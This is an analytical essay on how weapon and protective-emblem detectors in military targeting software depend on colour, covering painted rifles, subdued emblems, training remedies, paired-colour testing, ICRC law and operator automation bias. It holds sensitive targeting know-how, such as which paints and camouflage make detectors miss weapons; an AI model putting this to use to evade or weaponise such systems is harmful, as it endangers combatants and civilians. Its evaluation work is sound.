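Just Security replies that an enemy's crimes neither permit indiscriminate attacks nor remove the duty to protect civilians. That settles the legal point, but an army that suspects misuse may still switch the function off. A stronger practical reply is that soldiers already face false emblems without any software. If the detector only alerts an operator, who can look for other evidence such as a mounted gun, a false emblem gives the enemy little advantage it doesn't already have. The risk is much greater if the weapon aborts an attack on its own.

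Electronic certificates could make emblems harder to misuse. In the scheme by Hinck and colleagues, a neutral body such as the ICRC would issue a certificate for each emblem and could revoke it after misuse. A certificate takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, while a passive radio tag holds about 1 kilobyte, so the certificate might need compressing. Printing it as a QR code beside a painted cross would be impractical. A QR code that holds 2 kilobytes is about 150 squares wide. If it were printed half a metre across, a camera with the wide view described above would have to come within 3 metres to give each square 2 pixels.

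### Medical units that show no emblem

The opposite danger is that an operator treats a medical unit as unprotected because the detector has not labelled it. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 vehicles in an area are medical, five of those 10 have their emblems covered, and the detector labels four of the other five. If it raises no false alarms, six of the 96 unlabelled vehicles are medical. The missing label lowers the chance that a given vehicle is medical only from 10% to about 6%.

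Other signals can help, but none is decisive. The treaty text in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, allows medical units to use distinctive signals, and allows temporary medical aircraft that can't carry the emblem to use them instead. For example, medical vehicles may show a flashing blue light, but other vehicles may use one too unless the parties to the conflict agree otherwise. Software also has to examine several frames of video, because a single frame may fall between flashes.

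Stretchers and the posture of wounded people are further clues, which Hinck and colleagues want networks to learn. These clues don't depend on an emblem's colour, and they also cover wounded soldiers, who seldom wear an emblem. But they are harder to recognise than a cross. A soldier lying in ambush can look much like a wounded one from above, and fighters could learn to imitate whatever posture the software treats as protected.

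Just Security notes that aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, as soldiers do, and may display their organisation's logo instead of a treaty emblem. Even a detector that recognised every red cross would not label a convoy marked only with such a logo.

The display can at least avoid implying that a truck has no emblem when the image is too coarse to show one. Given an estimated distance, software can calculate how large an emblem would appear. In the wide view, a half-metre cross on a truck 500 metres away would be less than 2 pixels across, so the display should state that the image is too coarse to show it. At 30 metres the same cross would be about 28 pixels across, and a missing label would be stronger evidence that the truck has no emblem, provided that the side where the crew would have painted it was in view.

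## What makes a detector less dependent on colour?

Varying the colours in the training images is easy, and it works well when paint changes an object's hue. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) found that it recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to changed hues in image classification tests. But the usual version does little for a black rifle painted tan, and nothing for a rifle whose outline blends completely into the sand. Nearly all the measured gains, for this and other remedies, come from photographs of flowers, cars and military vehicles, so applying them to painted weapons is an inference.

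### Photographs of the missing colours

The most direct remedy is to retrain the detector on photographs of tan and green rifles. Work at TNO gives a rough idea of how many photographs a detector needs. In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle. With 2, 8 and 24 real photographs of each type, a Mask R-CNN detector reached a mean average precision of 27.2%, 55.4% and 72.2% respectively. That detector had to learn new types of vehicle, whereas one that already recognises black rifles should need fewer photographs of tan ones, because the shape is the same. The photographs still have to vary, because if all 24 came from one firing range, the detector would also learn to associate the rifles with that background.

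If only a few photographs of a rare colour are available, the training software can repeat them. In a set of 990 pictures of black rifles and 10 of sand-coloured ones, using each sand-coloured picture 20 times raises their share from 1% to about 17%, but the network may then memorise those ten pictures. Lengyel and colleagues tried a similar correction on a small set of coloured digits, giving rare examples more weight, and their results did not change significantly.

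Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data* that collecting and labelling real images takes a lot of time and money. No collection will include every colour soldiers might choose. But real photographs contain weak outlines and worn paint, which are hard to imitate well in synthetic images.

### Random colours during training

Colour augmentation randomly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each training image while keeping the original boxes and labels. It is meant to stop the detector from relying on colour to recognise objects.

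Suppose a training photograph shows a sand-coloured rifle (RGB 190, 165, 125). Shifting the photograph's hues by a third, a half or two thirds of the colour wheel makes the rifle pale green, pale blue or pale violet. All four versions have the label "rifle". A common training loss is −ln(score for the correct label), which is close to zero when the score is close to 1. The table compares two imaginary detectors.

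| Rifle | Score if the detector relies on colour | Loss | Score if it relies on shape | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand (original) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Pale green | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Pale blue | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Pale violet | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.90 | | 0.22 |

The detector that relies on colour has the lower loss on the original photograph, so training on that photograph alone favours it. When training uses all four versions, the detector that relies on shape has a much lower loss, so the model learns to use the outline, the magazine and the grip.

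A developer who recolours single objects should recolour other objects, such as brooms, tripods and cameras, as well as rifles. If the software recoloured only rifles, an odd colour would become a sign of a rifle, and the detector might report a violet broom as a rifle.

Lengyel and colleagues trained a ResNet with and without random colours, using eight collections of photographs. They then tested it on the original photographs and on versions with hues shifted all the way round the colour wheel. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the collections, and includes the researchers' own colour-equivariant network, which has colour handling built into its early layers.

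| Training | Flowers | Flowers, shifted | Cars | Cars, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Random colours | 68.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Colour-equivariant network | 68.4 | 33.3 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Both | 71.7 | 71.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

Training with random colours almost eliminated the loss on shifted pictures and raised accuracy on the original cars by 4 points. But the augmentation has to include the relevant kind of change. AugMix, a popular method that blends several altered copies of an image but does not normally shift hues, gave the highest accuracy on the original flowers, 75.5%, but only 16.0% on the shifted ones.

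Colour augmentation has a serious limit for guns. Hue shifts leave a black rifle black, and raising the brightness by 40% only changes its RGB values from 30 to 42, far below the 190, 165 and 125 of sand paint. A developer whose training set contains only black rifles could therefore use colour augmentation and still train the detector only on black rifles.

The developer can instead mark the rifle's pixels and recolour them, which works better with pictures of light-coloured rifles than black ones. If a black rifle's pixel values range only from 20 to 40, making it tan stretches those 20 steps about sixfold, which exaggerates noise and leaves visible bands.

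Converting all images to greyscale doesn't solve the problem either, because the difference in brightness remains. Removing colour can also reduce accuracy. Lengyel and colleagues tested CIConv, a network layer that replaces colours with measurements designed to stay stable under different lighting. On cars it scored 79.5% on the original photographs and 78.7% on the shifted ones. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, it scored 38.8%, against 71.3% for an ordinary network. A detector for red crosses also needs colour to tell them from other crosses. ChromaGuard, the training method in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but never hue. It trains on the combinations, within set limits, that cause the most errors. That would suit an emblem detector, but it wouldn't train a rifle detector to recognise rifles painted green.

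Software can also vary the network's features instead of the image. Each feature channel has an average *μ* over the image, and each response *f* in that channel becomes:

*f*′ = *a* · (*f* − *μ*) + *b* · *μ*

The random factors *a* and *b* are usually close to 1. Changing *b* shifts the channel's average and changing *a* scales its contrast, but strong responses stay in the same places. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by TNO and the Swedish defence research agency FOI, describe an experiment in which applying these random changes to the first few layers helped object detectors on unfamiliar images.

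Augmenting the training data cannot restore an edge that the camera did not record. Stein and colleagues used random colour changes in all their training runs, and their detector still did much worse on camouflaged vehicles.

### Synthetic images in many paints

Developers can render a computer model of a rifle in any colour or pattern. In domain randomisation, they vary the colours, patterns, backgrounds and lighting widely across the training images. *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) explains that if everything else varies, the object's basic geometry is the only thing the images share. Colour then no longer helps the detector identify the object. Developers can also place a tan rifle on tan ground, so that the detector trains on weak outlines as well as unusual colours.

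An early demonstration, *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), applied the method to detecting real objects in street scenes. The synthetic images also contained random flying shapes as distractions. A detector trained on these images and then on real photographs did better than one trained on the real photographs alone.

For the TNO experiments, Heslinga and colleagues placed 3D models of the 15 vehicle types in 100 panoramic scenes and rendered 12,000 images from different angles and distances. They rendered another 12,000 using only four scenes, one surface texture per vehicle, and far fewer angles and distances. The table gives the mean average precision, in per cent, of Mask R-CNN and GroundingDINO on real photographs. Stein and colleagues later used GroundingDINO.

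| Training images | Mask R-CNN | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, varied | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| 2 real per type | 27.2 | 23.7 |
| 2 real per type + simulated, varied | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| 24 real per type | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| 24 real per type + simulated, little variation | 72.1 | 88.4 |
| 24 real per type + simulated, varied | 76.2 | 90.1 |

Simulated images alone weren't enough, but adding them roughly doubled the score when only two real photographs per type were available. Varied images helped more than uniform ones, but it's unclear how much of this came from paint, because the textures, backgrounds, angles and distances all changed together. The varied set had only three or four textures per vehicle, so it was far from a test of random colours.

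Image generators can produce training pictures without a 3D model. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, adapted a generator to each of the same 15 vehicle types using eight real photographs per type. A detector trained on those photographs alone scored 62.9% at an overlap requirement of 50%. Adding generated pictures raised the score to 70.9%, and adding 3D simulations instead raised it to 77.8%. The generated pictures often didn't match the requested viewing angle, so a developer who requests a particular paint would have to check that the pictures show it.

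A detector can also learn a generator's mistakes from generated images. Stein and colleagues found tank barrels that were too large or missing. With images from one generator, Flux.2, the score on camouflaged vehicles fell from 61.4% when a quarter of the training images were generated to 30.0% when all of them were. Training only on images from another generator, Qwen, did much less damage, giving a score of 54.9%. Removing the visibly faulty images, about a tenth of the total, made no meaningful difference, so some of the harmful flaws were probably too subtle to see.

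Researchers disagree somewhat about how realistic synthetic images need to be. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found that adding variation helped more than adding realism. But in Stein and colleagues' experiment, realistic generated foliage helped far more than black bars. Both findings make sense if the best choice depends on what the developer knows. A realistic imitation is useful for a particular type of camouflage net, while a wide range of colours probably works better for paint that soldiers choose themselves. Hofmeijer and colleagues also caution that even very varied training images may not cover the conditions in which a detector will be used.

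### Networks that treat hues alike

Augmentation encourages a network to recognise the same shape in different colours. Colour-equivariant convolution builds this into the network. An ordinary filter that responds to a vertical red edge has to learn separately about green and blue edges. Lengyel and colleagues compute a filter's response for three versions of the same weights, with hues a third of the colour wheel apart. For this angle, the calculation just moves each colour value to the next channel:

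(*R*, *G*, *B*) → (*B*, *R*, *G*)

This changes the sand colour (190, 165, 125) to pale green (125, 190, 165). If the rifle is repainted in that green, the response that came from one version of the filter now comes from another. This property, called equivariance, lets the network reuse what it learned about the rifle's shape while keeping a record of its colour. A colour-invariant network would give the same response to both rifles and lose the colour information.

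Colour equivariance worked best when some colours were rare, which is also the problem with painted rifles. In one experiment, networks had to classify both a digit and its colour, and some combinations had very few training examples. An ordinary network got 71.6% right and the colour-equivariant one got 91.4%, with the largest gains on the rare combinations. Networks that discarded colour scored below 30% because they couldn't tell the colours apart.

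On photographs, the colour-equivariant network helped less than training with random colours. For cars with shifted hues, the network raised accuracy from 55.6% to 68.2%, while random colours raised it to 80.7%. Using both was no better than random colours alone on cars, but it added 3 points on flowers, where colour is more informative. The network was most accurate at the three hue shifts built into it and less accurate between them. A colour-equivariant layer with three hue versions and 3-by-3-pixel filters also needs about four times as many calculations as an ordinary one, which matters on a small drone.

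Black is again a problem, but later designs cover more of the change from black to tan. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) adds saturation and reports fewer classification errors under colour shifts than the networks by Lengyel and colleagues. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) covers hue, saturation and brightness. Saturation is harder to handle than hue because it has a minimum and a maximum, whereas hue is circular. Earlier treatments of saturation could therefore introduce errors, according to the 2026 paper, which represents saturation and brightness in circular form to avoid this. The gains published in 2023 and 2024 are for classifiers, and a detector also has to place the box correctly.

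### Large pretrained models

A developer can adapt a model pretrained on millions of varied images to detect weapons. Those images probably show many objects in many colours, and some large models rely more on shape than on texture. An open-vocabulary detector accepts written descriptions, so a user could search for "a rifle painted green" without retraining it.

The TNO studies tested three detectors on the same 449 photographs. With 24 real training photographs per vehicle type, Mask R-CNN scored 72.2%, and GroundingDINO, which had been pretrained on much larger collections of images and text, scored 85.6%. RF-DETR, the detector that Fokkinga and colleagues used, scored 77.1%. It processes images with DINOv2, one of the models with a preference for shape. The three detectors also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference in scores. With only two training photographs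 per type, GroundingDINO scored slightly lower than Mask R-CNN.

These scores are for ordinary photographs. In the 2026 experiment, GroundingDINO lost about 30 points on camouflaged vehicles despite its extensive pretraining. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that large pretrained models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images, especially in specialised fields such as the military.

Before choosing a model, a developer could measure how much its answers depend on colour. *ColorBench* (2025), a test for vision-language models, includes 493 photographs for this purpose, each with nine recoloured versions. Some versions recolour only the object in question, which is closer to painting a rifle than tinting the whole picture would be.

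Written descriptions might also help with training. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe methods that use phrases about weather or time of day to estimate how those conditions would change an image's features, then train the detector on the altered features. A developer could try the same with "covered in sand-coloured paint", though a method that works for fog or darkness may not work for paint. Large models also need more computing power, and their developers seldom publish enough about the training images for anyone to check how many tan rifles they include.

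### Thermal cameras and radar

Another way to reduce dependence on colour is to use a sensor that doesn't record it. The argument for this is based mostly on physics, not on tests in which detectors were shown painted rifles.

A thermal camera shows a rifle at 15 °C in front of a jacket at 22 °C as a clear dark shape, even if the rifle's paint matches the cloth exactly. Thermal imaging can therefore restore an outline that colour augmentation can't. But a rifle that has lain on the ground all night may be as cold as the soil and disappear from the thermal image.

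Radar is even less sensitive to ordinary paint, because a coat of paint is much thinner than the radar's wavelength. But a simple radar with a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide can't show the shape of a rifle 50 metres away, because at that distance it blurs together anything less than about 2 metres apart. Near-infrared cameras record more detail, but their images still depend on the paint.

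Each sensor also needs its own training images. The large pretrained models help less here because their image encoders learned mainly from ordinary colour pictures, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that these encoders may work poorly on thermal images.

Combining sensors can raise recall. If a colour detector and a thermal detector each find 60% of painted rifles and their failures are unrelated, together they find 84%. But both will miss many of the same rifles, because a distant or half-hidden rifle is difficult for either to detect. An operator who sees the detections from both will also see both sets of false alarms.

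### Warnings about unfamiliar images

If a detector can't handle every colour, it would help to know when its output is unreliable. Confidence scores don't always show this, because unfamiliar objects can also receive high scores. Many detectors calculate the log-odds of a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If a normal rifle has log-odds of 2.2, its score is 0.90. Ignoring any constant term, an unfamiliar object with the same features at twice the strength has log-odds of 4.4 and a score of 0.99. This high score means that the object is on the rifle side of the learned boundary, but doesn't show that the training set contained anything similar.

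A better check is to store the features of every training rifle and measure how far a new detection's features are from their nearest neighbours. If the developer sets the distance limit to include 99% of ordinary rifles, the software will flag about 1% of them, plus any painted rifle whose features fall outside the limit. The developer can also run several separately trained detectors and flag the objects on which they disagree. This needs more computing power, and detectors trained on the same black rifles may all make the same mistake.

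If the detector outputs no box for a rifle, checking its detections can't reveal the rifle. The software would have to examine the boxes below the confidence threshold or the image as a whole. There are very many low-scoring boxes, and most contain nothing of interest. A check on the whole image can recognise an unfamiliar desert, but it could easily miss a small tan rifle, which hardly changes the image's overall features.

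A warning also doesn't identify the object. It can show that the detector is working outside its training data, but the operator then has to look at the image or send a drone closer. If most warnings are about harmless things, such as a pink umbrella or a new type of tent, operators will probably start to ignore them.

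## How can colour dependence be tested, and do human operators catch the errors?

A tester can find out whether a detector depends on a rifle's colour by photographing the same scene twice and changing only the paint. No public test of this kind seems to exist for guns or emblems. It is also unclear whether operators would notice a miss caused by paint. In Australian experiments with 81 officer cadets, on-screen labels did not significantly affect decisions to shoot, but the scenes were fairly simple and about half the labels were wrong.

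### The same rifle in two colours

A basic test can be done with two rifles of the same model, one black and one tan. The tester photographs a mannequin holding the black rifle, then the tan one, because a living person would shift slightly between shots. The camera stays on a tripod with fixed exposure and white balance, since automatic settings may darken the whole picture in response to the paler rifle. A passing cloud can still change the light, so the tester photographs the tan rifle first in a random half of the scenes.

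The tester repeats this in many places, some sandy and some green, at distances where the detector finds some black rifles and misses others. The table shows invented results for 200 scenes.

| | Tan rifle detected | Tan rifle missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black rifle detected | 150 | 20 |
| Black rifle missed | 5 | 25 |

Recall is 85% for black (170 of 200) and 77.5% for tan (155 of 200), a difference of 7.5 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the tester can ignore the 175 scenes in which both rifles had the same result. If paint made no difference, each of the other 25 scenes would be equally likely to favour black or tan, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

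(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 9.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.003), so the effect is probably real. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 3 to 12 points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had photographed black rifles in 200 places and tan rifles in 200 other places and found the same two recall figures, p would be about 0.055, because differences in difficulty between places add noise. The scenes also have to be separate, since 200 frames from one video are closer to a single scene than to 200.

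The detector's result may also change between two photographs of the same black rifle, perhaps because of camera noise or a moving branch. Photographing the black rifle twice in each scene would show how often that happens. A tester who compares ten colours with black at the usual 5% significance level has a roughly 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if colour has no effect, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

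A short test without any misses can give false reassurance because, like the 21 failed attempts with printed patches, it sets only an upper limit. Sixty independent trials without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of about 5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 independent trials without a miss, and even then the result would apply only to scenes like those in the test.

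The same design works for emblems. The tester photographs one vehicle with a red cross on white, with a subdued cross and with no emblem, and reports recall separately for the two crosses. The photographs without an emblem show how often the detector reports one that isn't there.

### Changing the colour until detection fails

Recall at one threshold doesn't show how close the detector came to missing the rifles it found. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, describe a way to measure this margin. They add simulated fog, for example, to an image in steps of 2.5% until the detector's answer changes, either because it gives another class or because its box no longer overlaps the original one enough. The strength of the fog at that step is the image's "first failure coefficient":

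first failure = the smallest strength *i* at which the answer for the altered image differs from the answer for the original

They average this over all the test images, so a higher figure means that the detector tolerates more distortion. Their test used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and seven kinds of weather and lighting. The table gives some of the averages in per cent. (Detectron2 is a software library with several detectors, so the name alone doesn't identify the model.)

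| Detector | All seven | Fog | Darkening | Brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71.9 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| YOLOv11s | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.5 | 25.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 43.0 | 59.0 | 88.6 | 24.0 |
| Detectron2 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 88.5 | 16.5 |

Three of the four detectors seem far more sensitive to brightening than to darkening, which would be relevant to a black rifle painted tan. But the software altered the whole picture, and a 20% brightening isn't necessarily as large a change as a 20% darkening.

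The average is also a poor safety limit. Pettersen and Zhu infer from the 70% average that Faster R-CNN will fail in fog thicker than that. But the standard deviation was 18.4 points, so if the results roughly followed a bell curve, about one image in six failed before the fog reached 52%. The method also compares each output with the detector's own first output, which may be wrong. A detector that labels a truck as a boat in both clear weather and fog gets a high score.

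A tester could apply the method to paint by using software to mark the rifle's pixels and shift their colour in steps from black (RGB 30, 30, 30) towards sand (190, 165, 125). Halfway along, the rifle would be brownish grey (about 110, 98, 78). A detector that first failed 20% of the way to sand would depend much more on black than one that first failed at 80%. The tester should separately count rifles that the detector misses even in black, because they have no step at which detection first fails.

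With paint, however, detection may fail and then recover. On a uniform with a brightness of 110, the rifle starts out darker than the cloth, matches it about 58% of the way to sand and then stands out again because it is paler. It is safer to test every step, because a tester who stopped at the first miss might conclude that the detector can't find sand-coloured rifles, when it only misses those that match the uniform. Pettersen and Zhu also say it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one strength fails at every higher one. In their snow test, confidence fell sharply at the first step and then gradually rose, which they attribute to how the software draws snow.

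They add that the simulated strengths need to correspond to something measurable outdoors, such as visibility in metres. This is easier with paint, because each step is a colour that can be mixed. The tester could spray a few real rifles in colours close to where the detector began to fail and check whether the digital result holds.

In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu retrained detectors that find coloured cones beside a racetrack. Orange cones had been rare in the original training images. After training with more orange cones and simulated bad weather, the average first failure rose from 83.9% to 89.6%. Further training brought no improvement, and in snow all the retrained detectors did worse than the original. The results aren't broken down by cone colour, so they don't show whether the added orange cones helped. But they suggest that a developer who retrains a detector on tan rifles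 should repeat the old tests as well as running the new one.

### Should armies have to test for emblems?

In April 2026 Just Security, an online law and security journal, called for the US Department of Defense to require tests of emblem recognition. It argued that targeting systems learn mainly to detect threats, while emblems and aid organisations' logos "appear to be absent from training sets or treated as background noise". This is plausible, since much battlefield footage shows combat. But armies seldom publish their training data, and Just Security doesn't name any dataset in which it looked for emblems. The maker of Athena AI says its software recognises a red cross, so the claim may not hold for every military product.

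According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no standard for measuring whether they do. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons, and the department's guidance on responsible AI emphasises ethical principles. Anyone can read the directive to see whether it mentions emblems. The further claim that testers fail to check for emblems is an inference, because the test plan for a particular weapon may be secret and could include them.

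Just Security also argues that this gap violates the duty to take feasible precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the matching rule of customary law. The United States has never ratified the protocol, so for the United States the argument depends on the customary rule.

None of the incidents in the article is known to involve a detector that missed a protective emblem. In Kabul in 2021 and in southern Lebanon in 2023, missiles killed civilians after people had loaded water jugs into cars. Just Security suggests that software may have matched the loading to the pattern of a car bomb, but acknowledges that outsiders can't know how the targets were selected. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but an aid organisation's logo isn't a treaty emblem. These cases are reasons to worry about software that recommends targets,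 but they give little support to the claim about emblems.

Under the proposal, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would add pass-or-fail tests. A system would pass if it didn't recommend a strike when a protective emblem was present. Before deployment, regional commanders would also have to confirm that testers had validated the system for local aid workers and civilian conditions. The ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards.

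A pass or fail test is a good idea because it gives developers a clear target, but software could pass a badly designed one without recognising the emblem. Software that never recommends a strike would always pass. So would software that ignores the emblem but classifies an ambulance as an ordinary van and therefore doesn't recommend attacking it. Paired photographs of the same military truck, with and without a red cross, would avoid both problems. If the software recommended attacking only the unmarked truck, that would show the emblem had changed its recommendation.

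The rule would also have to specify the number of trials and the size, distance and colour of the emblems. A system could pass 60 trials and still overlook one emblem in 20. Just Security doesn't discuss subdued emblems, and a pass on clean red crosses wouldn't show whether the system can detect a black cross on olive cloth.

### What the ICRC says about predictability and verification

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper covers autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It expressly excludes software that only advises a person, so it doesn't cover a detector that labels objects on an operator's screen. It becomes relevant when the detector's output can trigger a strike.

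The ICRC says the user of such a weapon must be able to predict its effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". That requires knowing how the sensors work, what the weapon treats as a target and what could cause an error, including the time of day, the weather and enemy deception. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. It doesn't discuss paint, but by the same reasoning, a commander who doesn't know whether a lorry in camouflage colours would trigger the weapon can't predict whom it will strike.

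The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it expects many weapons that use machine learning to fall into this category. Paired colour tests could provide part of this understanding, though perhaps not enough to satisfy the ICRC. A detector's error rate may change sharply when it encounters an untested colour, which weakens the comparison with ordinary munitions, whose reliability armies also know only as a percentage.

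The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC says attackers must keep their information up to date until the attack begins and, as far as feasible, during it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. In the ICRC's view, technical features in a weapon don't by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. By that logic, an emblem detector could support a commander's checks but not replace them.

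States must review the legality of a new weapon, and the ICRC says they must do so again after a change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Retraining a weapon's detector on tan rifles or subdued emblems to fix a colour problem could easily count as such a change, in which case the army would need a new legal review as well as new test results.

The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under that ban, detecting a rifle could not trigger an attack on the person carrying it, so painted rifles would matter less for these weapons. These are recommendations, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits already follow from existing law.

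### The shoot or no-shoot experiments

When a person decides whether to shoot, a detector's mistake matters only if it changes that decision or stops the person from noticing something. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this in August and September 2024 with cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner at a remote weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, who had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish.

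One series of clips showed a person in military or civilian clothes producing a rifle or a camera, and the other showed a man or woman producing a gun or a phone. Each situation had three versions, with correct, incorrect or no labels. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect. The researchers thought the weapons might have been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets.

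The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round, although the earlier pilot study had suggested some influence. The object the person was holding often made a significant difference. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct decision when the labels were incorrect. The rifle and camera figures are for a person in military clothing.

| Object | Correct decision | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
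|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | hold fire | 86% | 74% |

The cadets therefore usually shot the person with the camera, and the researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Detectors may confuse the same two objects, so an operator isn't always a good check on a detector.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They report that cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. The chart's caption suggests instead that 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. In that case, the cadets fired in about two thirds of the clear clips, although only about half showed an armed person.

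### Why "no significant effect" is weak evidence

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of labels. For the blurred clips with the rifle and camera, correct labels raised the log-odds of a correct decision by an estimated 0.14 compared with the average of the three versions. The standard error was 0.3, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.73. If cadets were right half the time on average, correct labels could have lowered that to as low as 39% or raised it to as high as 67%.

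The cadets also had good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos and colleagues point out that the briefing had warned the cadets of possible errors. Half the labels were wrong by design, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. For future experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest labels that are right 80% of the time, with the errors placed at random. They also recommend more people in each scene, less time to decide and less obvious behaviour, because some cadets found the enemy unrealistically easy to recognise.

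The experiments can't measure a detector's accuracy because the labels were imitations. The researchers also didn't vary the weapons' colours. Neither series of experiments tested emblems, though the team had made its own version of a Red Cross flag for experiments with military AI software.

The clips also didn't show the most likely effect of unusual paint. A detector that overlooks a tan rifle would probably still label the people and vehicles around it, so the operator would see a working display with one label missing. In the experiments, the unlabelled clips had no labels on anything, so cadets knew that they had to judge for themselves. An operator with a partly labelled picture may assume that the software has already checked everything in it.

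### When people trust the software too much

Psychologists call the tendency to overvalue a computer's judgement "automation bias". It can cause omission errors, such as overlooking a tan rifle that the system hasn't labelled. It can also cause commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence, for example by shooting a photographer because the screen displays the label "rifle". Dobos and colleagues also discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it spreads the blame if things go wrong.

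For this they cite work on automation from 1996, 1999 and 2006, which predates modern object detectors. They also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and this matches what the cadets said. The two tendencies are compatible if people rely too much on software that is usually right and too little on software they have just seen make a mistake.

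If so, the cadets' scepticism may not carry over to a detector that fails only on unusual colours. An operator might watch it label black rifles correctly for months and have good reason to trust it. If the operator then faced a unit with tan rifles, many of the misses would come close together, while the operator still trusted the detector. Unlike an obviously wrong label, a miss also gives the operator no visible mistake to learn from.

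This trust can greatly increase the number of weapons missed. In the invented paired test, the detector missed 22.5% of the tan rifles. If an operator searches the whole picture independently and misses 10% of rifles, the operator and detector both miss about 2% of the tan ones. If the operator looks only where the software has drawn a box, they miss at least 22.5%. Even an operator who searches the whole picture would probably leave more than 2% undetected, because a rifle that blends into sand is hard for both the operator and the detector to see.

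An experiment could measure this by combining the paired photographs with the shoot or no-shoot task. One group of operators would use a real detector on scenes with black rifles until they had learned how reliable it was. Some later scenes would contain tan rifles that the detector had missed, with its labels for other objects still on the screen. A second group would see the same scenes without any labels. If the first group overlooked more tan rifles, the detector would have made its operators worse at finding them.
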